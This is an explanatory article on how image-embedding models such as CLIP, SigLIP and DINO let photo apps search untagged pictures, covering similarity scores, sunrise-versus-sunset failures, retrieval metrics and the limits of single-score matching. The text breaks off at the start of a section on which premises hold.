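# How image models recognise "sunset" or "my dog" in untagged photos, and where they fail

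## What it means to find a photo that nobody has tagged

Content-based photo search means finding pictures by what they show when nobody has labelled them. Photo apps on phones and in cloud storage let users type "sunset", "meal" or "dog" and get back matching pictures from a library of thousands. Older search tools relied on captions, tags or file names, but private photos seldom have any that help. *How image search works at Dropbox* (Berg, 2021) gives the example of a picnic photo that the camera named 2017-07-04 12.37.54.jpg. Cameras also record the time and often the place, and *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) reported that Google's early system used such facts to supplement tags that software generated from the picture itself. The software has to work out everything else from the pixels, the coloured dots that make up a digital image.

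### From pixels to a search result

Suppose a user photographs an orange sky over a harbour. The app runs the picture through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding usually has several hundred entries and marks a point or direction in a space where similar things should lie close together. The app stores it in a database. Weeks later the user types "sunset", and a second encoder turns that word into a list of the same length. The app scores every stored embedding against the query's embedding, sorts the photos by score and shows those above some cut-off. Researchers call this text-to-image retrieval, which means ranking images by a written query.

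Ente's *Machine Learning*, which documents an encrypted photo-storage app, describes essentially this sequence. The app's two encoders come from MobileCLIP, Apple's adaptation of CLIP for phones. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, and the name now also refers to models built like it. CLIP learns from web images and their captions through contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. This makes it possible to compare a word with a photo.

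The usual score is cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1 and is high when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ente's *Image search on the Edge* (2023) gives a simple example with three numbers per word: cat is [0.25, 0.5, 0.25], dog is [0.5, 0.1, 0.4] and tiger is [0, 0.9, 0.1]. The products add up to 0.475 for cat and tiger and to 0.13 for dog and tiger. Ente doesn't divide by the lengths; doing so gives scores of about 0.86 and 0.22. In a real search, a photo's embedding replaces one of the words' lists, and the arithmetic is the same.

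In *Run CLIP on iPhone to Search Photos*, mazzzystar (2022) explains that the app Queryable keeps its image and text encoders separate because the query changes all the time while the library stays fixed. The phone can compute every image embedding once, in advance, and then needs only one new text embedding per search, which makes it possible to search tens of thousands of photos in real time. Apple reports that its own scene-analysis network takes under 9.7 milliseconds on the phone's neural processor, and at that rate 20,000 photos would take a little over three minutes. But because the app computes the image embeddings before the user enters a query, anything the encoder leaves out is missing from every later search, unless the app goes back to the pixels.

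### A fixed list of labels, or any text at all

In the Dropbox system that Berg describes, an image classifier instead gave each photo a score for each of about 8,500 categories, which could be objects (tree), scenes (wedding) or properties of the picture (black-and-white). A search for "beach" could then return the photos with the highest beach scores, but a search for "shore" would return nothing if the list lacked that word.

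Dropbox bridged the gap with word vectors, lists of numbers in which words of similar meaning lie close together. The software computes the cosine similarity between the query's vector and the vector of each category name, and sets negative values to zero. This yields a weight m for every category. If p is the classifier's score for the same category in a given photo, the relevance of that photo is, apart from normalisation,

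s = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + m_C p_C

where C is the number of categories. "Shore" has a large weight for beach, so beach photos rise to the top. The French word *chien* lies close to "dog", so the same method works across languages without a translation step. Berg also found that one could keep only the ten largest weights of the query and the fifty largest scores of each photo without harming the results, which cut the index from about 80 kilobytes per photo to 500 bytes.

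Word vectors let more query words reach the existing categories, but they don't add new ones. If no category separates a harbour seal from a sea lion, no query word can. Dropbox also split most multi-word queries into parts and looked for photos that matched all of them, so a search for "dog playing in snow" looked for a dog, playing and snow, regardless of how they were related. A CLIP-type app encodes the phrase as a whole. Ente's *Magic Search*, a user guide, suggests the query "the red motorcycle next to a fountain", which no developer had to foresee. This openness makes the system harder to test. A developer can test 8,500 categories one by one but not every possible sentence, and a text encoder returns an embedding for any string of letters, even if no photo matches it.

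Some systems combine the two designs. In 2017 Facebook described a photo search that compared the query with both tags and embeddings, used a fast first ranking to narrow the results, and then reordered the remaining photos with a neural network.

### Sunset, meal, my dog

Some queries, such as "sunset", describe a whole scene. The signs of a sunset, a low sun and a band of warm colour, tend to fill much of the frame, and nearly everyone would agree on which photos show one. Beaches, forests and city skylines are similar.

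Finding photos of activities and ideas requires more than recognising objects. A tray of cakes in a shop window shows food but not a meal, because a meal is an occasion. A kiss is an interaction between two people, and a photo may be taken just before it happens. "Freedom" has no appearance of its own. Photographers suggest it with open roads, birds or raised arms, and two users could reasonably disagree about which pictures belong in the results.

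"My dog" is a personal concept, meaning one particular animal, person or object that matters to a user. Unlike "dog", it names an individual, so a photo of another dog of the same breed is a wrong result, and which individual it names depends on who is searching. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* gives the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of a landmark that users can search for. The bridge is also an individual, but its name means the same bridge to everybody, so a model can learn the connection from public pictures. It can't learn from public pictures which dog a particular user means by "my dog". A text encoder that receives only those words produces the same embedding for every user, so the app can at best rank photos by how well they match dogs in general, though the results will still look perfect to someone who owns one dog and photographs no others.

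To do better, the system needs information from the user. An older Facebook tool could interpret "my" in the query "My friends who live in San Francisco" because Facebook already stored who was friends with whom. Photo apps have long done something similar for faces. Ente's app detects the faces in each photo, computes an embedding for each face and groups similar ones into clusters that the user can name. Apple likewise recognises particular people in a user's library and lets the user confirm them.

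Once the name is there, a user can include it in a longer description. A writer for 9to5Mac, looking for an old picture of a newborn, typed "Theo lying on table at epcot" and got two matching photos. That query combines a personal name, a posture and a place with a public name. Berg ended the Dropbox article with a similar request, for all the photos "from my picnic with my dog", and remarked that a few years earlier such a search had worked only in films.

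### Three questions, and the case of sunset against sunrise

A search can fail because the distinction it depends on isn't visible in the pixels, because the model's representation doesn't preserve it, or because the search words don't retrieve the images that show it. It helps to check each possibility separately. Visual discriminability is how well one can read a distinction from image embeddings alone, so it concerns the representation. Linguistic addressability is how well a written query retrieves the images that show the distinction, so it concerns the search words.

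Telling a sunset from a sunrise is a good test of what pixels contain, because the two look much alike even though everyone knows they are different events. Live Science's *Do Sunrises Look Different from Sunsets?* summarises the work of the atmospheric physicists David Lynch and William Livingston, who say that twilight is symmetric about midnight, with the same optical phenomena occurring in the evening and, in reverse order, in the morning. They name two exceptions to this symmetry. Human eyes are adapted to daylight at dusk and to darkness at dawn, which changes what people see but not what a camera records. Evening air also holds more dust and pollution than morning air, which does leave a trace in a photo, though haze can have other causes. The direction of the sun's movement would settle the question, but a single still photo doesn't show it.

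Zhou, Gao and Wu (2017), in *Sunrise or Sunset*, tested how well people and neural networks can tell sunrise from sunset using only the picture. They collected 12,970 pictures, half of each kind, from 128 webcams in over 30 countries. They avoided photo-sharing sites because many pictures there carry both labels. Twenty volunteers got about 52% right without preparation, compared with 50% for guessing, and 64% after reading tips online. An ordinary neural network scored 80% on new pictures from the webcams it was trained on, but only 53% on pictures from other webcams, so it had probably memorised how particular places look in the morning and evening. The researchers then trained a network on pairs of pictures, one sunrise and one sunset from the same camera on the same day, which forced it to use the differences between them. It scored 71.5% on new cameras when given one picture at a time.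 The pixels therefore hold some evidence, but a search that relied on it would still get more than a quarter of such cases wrong.

Models that estimate the hour a photo was taken have trouble with the same symmetry between morning and evening. Lin, Hu and Jiao (2025), in *What Time Tells Us?*, trained a model on about 118,000 photos with checked timestamps. Its best version identified the right hour for 26% of test photos, and all the models they compared sometimes confused morning hours with the corresponding evening ones. Shatwell, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *GT-Loc*, report an average error of 2.7 hours and say the periods near sunrise and sunset are particularly hard.

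General-purpose models have also had trouble telling sunrise from sunset. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that take images as input on 1,455 photos from 80 countries. The models often confused the two, which put their time estimates off by ten to twelve hours. Some seem to have mostly favoured one answer rather than told the two apart. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right on 56% of the sunsets and 6% of the sunrises, and Gemma 3 27B on 32% of the sunsets and 62% of the sunrises. Graduates in geology and geography identified the phase of the day correctly in 92% of cases, against 64% for the best model. The 92% covers six phases, including night and midday, so it doesn't measure how often experts can tell dawn from dusk. The test included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may do better.

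A timestamp may show whether a photo was taken at sunrise or sunset when the image alone does not. Zhou and colleagues labelled their webcam pictures by calculating the local times of sunrise and sunset for each camera's position, and a photo app that has the time and place of a picture could do the same. This works only if the camera's clock is right, and Lin and colleagues warn that many photos in large public collections have wrong timestamps, often because of an unadjusted time zone. An error of an hour or two matters little here, but a camera still set to the time of another continent can record an evening photo as a morning one.

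The same experiments show why the representation should be examined separately. Zhou's two networks started from the same pretrained model and received the same kind of picture, but only one extracted features that still worked on new cameras. Encoders that weren't trained for this task also differ. Lin and colleagues added the same small module to several fixed encoders and trained it to name the hour. It was right 20.6% of the time with CLIP and 9.5% with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The comparison is uneven because their DINOv2 was a smaller version, but Shatwell and colleagues used large versions of both and also found a lower error with CLIP, 2.84 hours against 3.25.

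A search can fail because of its wording even when the software has already made the distinction the user wants. Ente's face clustering may put all the pictures of one child into one group, but no query will find that group by name until the user has typed the name in. Ordinary vocabulary causes a milder version of this problem, because one word can work better than another on the same photos and embeddings. Ente advises users to try "automobile" or "vehicle" when "car" does not work well, and notes that English queries usually give the best results.

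### Precision, recall and the threshold

A photo search can make two kinds of error: returning wrong photos and missing right ones. In a library of 5,000 photos, 40 of which show a sunset, suppose a search for "sunset" returns 50 photos, and 30 of these are sunsets. Precision, the share of returned photos that are right, is 30/50 or 60%. Recall, the share of right photos that the search returned, is 30/40 or 75%. The user can see the 20 wrong photos but may never notice that ten sunsets are missing. Accuracy, the share of all photos sorted correctly, is no help here because this search scores 99.4% (4,970 of 5,000) and one that returned nothing would score 99.2%.

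Raising the threshold, the lowest score at which the app still shows a photo, can remove wrong results but also hide right ones. With a stricter threshold, the same search might return 20 photos, 18 of them right, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. With a looser one, it might return 200, including 38 of the 40 sunsets, and the user would have to scroll through 162 wrong photos to see them. With no threshold, a search for "giraffe" would return photos even from a library without giraffes, because some photos would still rank highest.

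Researchers often avoid the choice by scoring the ranking itself. Recall@K is the share of all the right photos that appear in the first K results. The invented library has 40 sunsets, so if nine of the first ten results are sunsets, Recall@10 is 9/40, or 22.5%. A perfect ranking would score 25%. Some papers use the same name for the share of queries that return at least one right image in the first K results. The two definitions agree when each query has exactly one right answer. Recall@K never falls as K grows. When Shatwell and colleagues searched webcam pictures by time and place together, their system scored 6.7% at K = 1, 24.6% at K = 5 and 38.5% at K = 10.

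Mean average precision (mAP) measures the quality of the whole ranking. The average precision for one query is found by calculating the precision of the list down to each correct photo, then averaging these values over all the correct photos. If the three correct photos are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/5, which average 0.87. If they are at ranks 3, 4 and 5, the average falls to 0.48, although the first five results contain the same three photos. The mAP is the mean of these averages over many queries. It suits a user who wants good results near the top, while someone assembling an album of every sunset since 2015 should care more about recall.

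All of these numbers depend on someone deciding which photos are right. Suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong results in the example are sunrises, that the library contains 15 sunrises in total, and that the user is just as happy with sunrises. Precision then becomes 42/50, or 84%, and recall 42/55, or 76%, although the search results are the same. For "my dog", only the owner can decide which photos are right. Ente, which has no access to its customers' pictures, reports that it has no correct answers to test its face clusters against, and that a method that works very well on one library can do terribly on another.

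## How training on captions lets a model score a photo against any word

An image classifier of the kind Dropbox used normally learns its categories from photos that people have already sorted. A CLIP-type model trains only on web images and their captions, yet it still learns categories such as "sunset". CLIP keeps most of the classifier's design and replaces one part.

### What a classifier learns besides its labels

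ImageNet, the best-known collection of sorted photos, has a standard training set of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A neural network trained on it has two parts. The first part, made of many layers, turns a picture's pixels into a list of numbers called features. The second part is a final layer that holds one list of weights per category. To score a category, this layer multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. Training adjusts both parts until the labelled category usually scores highest.

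Features that separate 1,000 categories are useful for other categories too. A network that can tell a husky from a wolf and a bus from a lorry probably responds to fur, snouts, wheels and windows, even if no label names them. Researchers found early on that features learned from ImageNet worked well on a wide range of other tasks (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). A developer who wants a new "sunset" category can therefore keep the layers, collect some labelled sunsets and train only a new list of weights.

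A new category still needs examples, and the developer has to think of it before a user searches for it. CLIP removes both requirements because its text encoder computes the list of weights from the category's name.

### CLIP: matching photos with their captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The researchers searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They gathered new pairs because existing collections were too small or too poorly described. One collection had 100 million photos, but many had only a camera's file name as their title, and only 15 million had a title or description in ordinary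 English.

CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. The network learned slowly, probably because many different texts can accompany the same picture. A photo of a sunset might come with "Sunset over the harbour", "Last evening of our holiday" or the name of a hotel. Predicting which words occur, regardless of order, was three times as efficient. Predicting only which caption belongs to which photo, the task CLIP uses, was four times as efficient as that.

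Each training step takes a batch of N pairs. The software rescales the embeddings of all photos and captions to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is simply a · b. The similarities form an N-by-N table with a row for each photo and a column for each caption. The N real pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries. An invented batch of three shows the principle:

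| | "Sunset over the harbour" | "Our dog on the lawn" | "Pasta for lunch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dog photo | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Pasta photo | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

A function called softmax turns each row into probabilities. It multiplies every similarity by a scale factor t, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials in that row. Writing s(i, j) for the similarity of photo i and caption j,

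p(caption j | photo i) = exp(t s(i, j)) / [exp(t s(i, 1)) + … + exp(t s(i, N))]

With t = 10, the exponentials in the first row are about 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so the right caption gets a probability of 79%. The same calculation down the first column shows how clearly the caption picks out its photo: 20.1, 3.3 and 2.2 give 78%. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, averages the negative logarithms of all these probabilities for the real pairs, in both directions:

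L = (1/2N) Σᵢ [−log p(caption i | photo i) − log p(photo i | caption i)]

The harbour photo and its caption have a loss of about 0.24 in each direction. Perfect matching would give a loss of 0, and random guessing among 32,768 candidates would give about 10.4.

The scale factor, the inverse of what researchers call the temperature, is needed because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Without it, the model would assign a photo's own caption a probability of only 0.02%, even if the photo had a similarity of 1 to that caption and −1 to the other 32,767. CLIP learns the scale during training, starting from a temperature of 0.07 (a scale of about 14). Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100 to keep training stable, and *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives a final temperature of 0.01, which corresponds to that cap.

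### Why photos captioned "sunset" end up together

The loss contains no term for "sunset", or for any other category. The grouping comes from the direction in which each training step moves the embeddings. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, the row part of the loss moves a photo's embedding in the direction

t × (embedding of its own caption − average of all caption embeddings in the batch)

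where the average gives each caption a weight equal to its current probability for that photo. The photo thus moves towards whatever distinguishes its own caption from the captions that compete with it.

Suppose one photo has the caption "Sunset over the harbour" and another "Sunset from our balcony". Most competing captions don't mention a sunset, so the word helps distinguish both photos, and training moves them partly in the same direction. "Harbour" also moves the first photo towards other harbour photos, and "balcony" moves the second towards other balcony photos. Each training step changes the encoder's weights, which apply to all images, so a photo with a low sun and an orange sky moves along with the captioned sunsets even if its own caption says only "Last evening of our holiday". The same happens to an uncaptioned photo on someone's phone.

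Two theoretical papers make this intuition more exact. *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that training on image-caption pairs is equivalent to a kind of contrastive training on images alone, where two images match if they are linked through the same text. *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023) treats the pairs as a network and shows that CLIP's training is a form of spectral clustering, which places strongly linked items close together. Its example is ten dog photos that all link to the text "dog". Both results describe an idealised version of training, and the second assumes that examples are drawn slightly differently than in CLIP. Neither guarantees that a real encoder will group photos the way a user has in mind.

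When a batch contains two sunset photos, the loss treats the first photo and the second caption as a mismatch, although the caption may fit both photos. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes the assumption that a caption is unrelated to every photo but its own as "usually noisy and imperfect". The model can still group sunset photos together. If two photos both have the caption "sunset", the loss is lowest when each gets a probability of 50%, which requires them to be equally similar to the caption.

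Captions also limit how finely a model can distinguish between similar concepts. Caption training does little to make the encoders separate two words that accompany nearly the same pictures, as "sunrise" and "sunset" often do on the photo-sharing sites that Zhou and colleagues avoided.

### SigLIP: one decision per pair

In CLIP's loss, the probability of each pair depends on every other entry in its row or column. Zhai and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced this with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair. Their model, SigLIP, passes each scaled similarity through the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is

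L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log[1 + exp(−z(i, j) (t s(i, j) + b))]

where z is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a mismatch. (The formula in the paper gives b the opposite sign, but this version follows the paper's code and fits its starting values.) Both t and the bias b are numbers that the model learns. The bias is there because mismatches vastly outnumber real pairs. It starts at −10, so an untrained model with similarities near 0 gives every pair a match probability of about 0.005%. The true share of matches in a batch of 32,768 is about 0.003%, and training can start without first having to correct a huge overestimate.

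Because the sigmoid loss scores each pair separately, computers can work through the table in blocks without adding up whole rows. On four of Google's chips, the researchers could fit batches of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss, against 2,048 with softmax. The sigmoid loss gave clearly better results with batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the difference shrank as batches grew. The researchers tried batches of up to a million pairs and found that about 32,000 was enough. The main benefit of the new loss is therefore that training takes fewer computing resources.

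*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds further training tasks. A second network takes the image encoder's output and learns to caption the image, find the region that a phrase describes, and describe a given region. This encourages the encoder to record where things are as well as what they are. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to produce the same output from a small crop as from the whole picture, and to fill in the features of hidden patches. For the smallest models, a larger model then helps select the most useful training examples. The training data cover 109 languages, though 90% of the image-text pairs come from English web pages. In a test with 36 languages, the large SigLIP 2 ranked the right photo first for 47% of text queries, compared with 31% for the large SigLIP.

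### Training on images alone

A network can also learn to group photos with no captions at all. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced a method called DINO that uses two copies of the same network, the student and the teacher. The software cuts several crops from one photo, some covering most of it and some only a small part, and alters their colours and sharpness. The teacher receives the large crops and the student receives all of them. Each produces a probability distribution over a set of outputs that have no names, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same photo:

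L = −Σₖ P_teacher(k) log P_student(k)

The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, rather than being learned separately. Both networks could match perfectly by producing the same result for every photo, so the method adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent any one from dominating and to keep them from becoming uniform.

A crop that shows a dog's ear must therefore lead to the same output as one that shows the whole dog. Position and exact colour are poor guides to it because they change from crop to crop, while the kind of animal stays the same. The altered colours may also be one reason DINOv2, a later version, did worse than CLIP when Lin and colleagues tested whether models could name the hour a photo was taken, since the colour of the light is a clue to the hour.

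To test the grouping, Caron and colleagues stored the features of ImageNet's training photos and chose each new photo's category by a vote among the nearest ones. This was right 78.3% of the time. They used human labels only for the vote, not to train the network. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022) clustered the DINO features of photos from 50 ImageNet categories. The clusters matched the categories with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for features from a network trained with labels.

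DINOv3 applies the same approach on a much larger scale. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public Instagram images, selected 1.689 billion of them for variety, and trained a network with 6.7 billion adjustable numbers. People still influenced what it learned, because a tenth of the training batches came entirely from ImageNet, whose pictures people had collected by category.

Such a network can't be searched with words. A cluster may contain only sunsets, but the word "sunset" has no embedding to compare with them. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that words can be added later by keeping a trained image model fixed and training only a text encoder to match captions to its embeddings. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) did this for DINOv2. In the first version, the fixed image encoder beat a CLIP model trained on the same data at classifying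 ImageNet photos (78.8% against 73.0%) but did worse at finding a photo from its description (30.2% against 38.0%). Retrieval improved a good deal in the finished model, dino.txt, which uses features from all parts of the image and has two added layers on the image side that adapt to the captions. The table compares large versions of four models. The dino.txt figures come from Jose and colleagues and the rest from Tschannen and colleagues. COCO is a collection of everyday photos with written descriptions, and each description has one right photo.

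| Model | ImageNet photos classified correctly | COCO descriptions that rank the right photo first |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5% | 36.5% |
| SigLIP | 80.5% | 51.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 82.5% | 54.7% |
| dino.txt | 81.4% | 45.4% |

The models differ in training data as well as method, so the table can't show how much any one change contributed. In the table, dino.txt is slightly better than SigLIP at naming the main object in a photo but clearly worse at finding a photo from a sentence. Jose and colleagues suspect the text encoder, which also did worse than CLIP's on text-only tests. A photo app using dino.txt would have good image features but would match them less well to a typed description.

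DINOv3 models are trained on photos without captions, but some of those photos contain words on signs, packaging and book covers. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) examined which words lie close together in various models. It found that in two large DINOv3 models, a word's nearest neighbours belonged to the same category as the word about as often as in a small CLIP model. A user still can't type a query into DINOv3 until someone adds a text encoder.

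### From similarities to a label, and why search is different

Zero-shot classification uses the same softmax as CLIP's training, with category names in place of captions. For example, a photo of an evening sky might have a similarity of 0.29 to "sunset", 0.27 to "sunrise" and 0.22 to "bonfire". With a scale of 100, the probabilities are proportional to exp(29), exp(27) and exp(22), which gives about 88%, 12% and 0.1%. At the scale of about 14 used at the start of CLIP's training, the same similarities would give about 47%, 35% and 17%.

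If the developer removes "sunset" from the list, the photo's similarities to the other two words stay the same, but only exp(27) and exp(22) remain, so "sunrise" rises from 12% to about 99%. The 99% means only that "sunrise" fits much better than "bonfire", not that the photo is 99% likely to show a sunrise.

The same thing happens with real models. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, found that models of this type often misclassify objects whose names are not on the list. Adding more names did not solve the problem and made the models worse at their original task. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, also found that accuracy falls as the vocabulary grows. This makes sense, because if the right name is already on the list, an extra name can only replace it at the top or leave the answer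 unchanged. A model can also give a wrong name a high probability when the right name is on the list. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, show an American Eskimo dog that a model labelled "Siberian husky" with high confidence.

In a search, the word is fixed and the app compares photos, so it can rank them by raw similarity without a list of alternative words. This order can differ from the order by softmax probability. Suppose a second photo has similarities of 0.27 to "sunset", 0.20 to "sunrise" and 0.20 to "bonfire". Its softmax probability for "sunset" is 99.8%, compared with the first photo's 88%, because its similarities to the other words are much lower. But a search for "sunset" ranks the first photo higher, because its similarity is 0.29 against 0.27. A search for "sunrise" ignores similarity to "sunset", so the first photo, which scores 0.27 for "sunrise", will probably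 appear in the results if the library has few real sunrises.

An app could use a photo's scores for rival words to reorder results, but it would have to know which rivals matter for each query. Using only the raw score for the query avoids that choice, though the app still has to decide how high a score counts as a match.

SigLIP lies between the two methods. According to *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024), it gives a yes-or-no probability for each pair of photo and text, and these probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. With an invented scale of 100 and bias of −28, the first photo would get 73% for "sunset", 27% for "sunrise" and 0.2% for "bonfire", and removing "sunset" would leave the other two unchanged. However, researchers typically apply softmax to SigLIP's scores when they use it to classify, according to *BiCLIP* (2026), so the results again depend on which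 words are in the list.

### Prompt templates

Text encoders are trained mostly on sentences, so a bare category name is an unusual input. Radford and colleagues therefore placed each name in a template, "A photo of a {label}.", which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. A more specific template also helps with words that have several meanings. ImageNet has categories for both the machine and the bird called "crane", and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. For a collection of pet photos, "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." worked well.

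The researchers then used 80 templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". They averaged the resulting text embeddings for each category into one, so classifying a photo took no more work than before. This added another 3.5 points on ImageNet, probably because averaging partly cancels out the effects of the individual wordings while keeping the effect of the category name.

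The results also depend on the name given to a category. Jose and colleagues noticed that "person" is rare in captions but "people" is common, and that the "building" category in one test set nearly always covered what a caption writer would call a facade. Replacing such names with words closer to the image embeddings improved their results without changing the images or the image encoder. Ente's advice to try "automobile" when "car" fails is a manual version of this.

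Training an ordinary classifier on CLIP's image embeddings with labelled photos gives an estimate of how much is lost by matching the embeddings to words instead. Radford and colleagues did this for a large set of test collections, and on most of them CLIP's word-based classification scored 10 to 25 points lower than the classifier trained on all the labels. The embeddings therefore contained distinctions that the category names did not fully capture. On average, though, the names did as well as a classifier trained on only four labelled photos per category. A name identifies the category directly, whereas one photo of a dog on a sofa could equally be an example of "dog", "sofa" or "living room". A user's own dog has no name that CLIP would recognise, so example photos work better for that search.

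### Is "zero-shot" a fair name?

The term "zero-shot" is older than CLIP and originally meant recognising a category without having seen any pictures of it. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) outlines the history. Early systems learned human-defined attributes, so software trained on other animals might recognise a zebra from "striped" and "four-legged". Later systems connected image features to word vectors, which already placed a new category's name near related names.

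CLIP has very probably seen thousands of photos whose captions contain "sunset", so recognising one isn't "zero-shot" in the older sense of recognising a class that was absent from training. Radford and colleagues use the term "in a broader sense", for performance on datasets that the model wasn't trained on. In their main result, CLIP used none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photos but classified 76.2% of the test photos correctly, about as many as a well-known earlier network. Others, such as Lafon and colleagues, still write that such models can sort images into classes "not seen during training", which is misleading for most everyday words.

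Whether captions count as labels is partly a matter of definition. Radford and colleagues note that earlier researchers had variously called much the same kind of training unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. "Weakly supervised" has since become common. Zhai and colleagues use the term "weak supervision" in the SigLIP paper, and both Siméoni and colleagues and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) class CLIP as weakly supervised.

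A caption is a label in that a person wrote it and it often names what is in the picture. But that person wasn't sorting photos into categories, and a caption that leaves out the sunset doesn't mean there is none. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) found that captions in a large public collection name objects and colours much more often than emotions or photo-editing effects, and that models trained on the collection did better on animals and objects than on emotions. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the amount of data.

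"Zero-shot" is therefore accurate in the sense that nobody supplied labelled examples for the task, but inaccurate if it suggests that the category was new to the model. For example, Ozdemir and colleagues split 200 bird species into "seen" and "unseen" groups, and trained their method for explaining CLIP's answers only on the seen ones. The original CLIP's accuracy was 46.8% on the seen species and 48.1% on the unseen ones. The split did not affect CLIP, which had already learned about birds from captions.

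## What can be proved about a single similarity score

A CLIP-type search reduces the match between a query and a photo to a single number. Better training can move the embeddings but can't change this design. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether any possible arrangement of embeddings would be good enough. They concluded that none can represent basic image content and also handle attribute binding (which property belongs to which object), spatial relations or negation. If they are right, no photo app of this kind will reliably find "red cube and blue ball", "dog to the left of the sofa" or "beach without people", whatever data its developers use.

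### The conditions

The proof applies to a simplified world with a limited number of objects. No object is a kind of another, and each has one typical image and one name. Objects can have attributes, such as colours, and appear in different places. In the table, i(x) is the embedding of an image of object x, t(x) is the embedding of its name, and x_a is object x with attribute a. The letters g and h stand for two different spatial relations, and ¬x means "not x". As in CLIP, all embeddings have length 1, so the dot product (·) of two embeddings is their cosine similarity.

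| Ability | Condition in words | Condition in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Basic content | An image is closer to the names of the objects in it than to other names | i(x, y) · t(x) > i(x, y) · t(z) |
| | Changing an attribute matters less than changing the object | i(x_a) · i(x_b) > i(x_a) · i(y) |
| Attribute binding | An object with an attribute is closer to the word for it than the same object without it | i(x_a) · t(a) > i(x_b) · t(a) |
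| | Swapping two objects' attributes changes the embedding | i(x_a, y_b) · i(x_b, y_a) < 1 |
| Spatial relations | Rearranging the same objects changes the embedding | i(x, g, y) · i(x, h, y) < 1 |
| | Images that share a relation are closer than images that don't | i(x, g, y) · i(x, g, z) > i(x, g, y) · i(x, h, z) |
| Negation | A text is further from its own negation than any other text is | t(x) · t(¬x) < t(y) · t(¬x) |
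| | An image of x is further from "not x" than from any other text | i(x) · t(¬x) < i(x) · t(y) |
| | Two negated texts are closer than the same texts without "not" | t(x) · t(y) < t(¬x) · t(¬y) |

The conditions with "< 1" are weak. They only require two embeddings to differ, since identical ones have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

### How "red cube, blue ball" comes to equal "blue cube, red ball"

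Kang and colleagues begin by looking for the best place for an image of two objects, x and y. It should be close to the image of each object alone and far from the images of all other objects, so they choose the embedding that maximises

i(x, y) · [i(x) + i(y) − sum of the embeddings of all other objects]

The proof relies on the assumption that the embeddings of all objects add up to roughly zero. The embeddings of the objects other than x and y then add up to roughly −i(x) − i(y), so the bracket becomes roughly 2i(x) + 2i(y). The best unit vector points in the same direction as the bracket, so the best embedding for an image of x and y is the sum of their embeddings, rescaled to length 1.

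A change of colour should move an object's embedding only slightly, and towards the word for the colour. The proof writes this as

i(red cube) = (1 − δ) i(cube) + p t(red)

where δ is small and p keeps the length at 1. If "red" is as close to cubes as it is to balls, p is the same for both.

Suppose an embedding has four numbers, one each for cube, ball, red and blue, and an image's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings. A red cube is [0.9, 0, 0.44, 0] and a blue ball is [0, 0.9, 0, 0.44], so an image of both is [0.9, 0.9, 0.44, 0.44]. A blue cube is [0.9, 0, 0, 0.44] and a red ball is [0, 0.9, 0.44, 0], which add up to the same list. The two images therefore get the same score for every query.

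### Which premises hold

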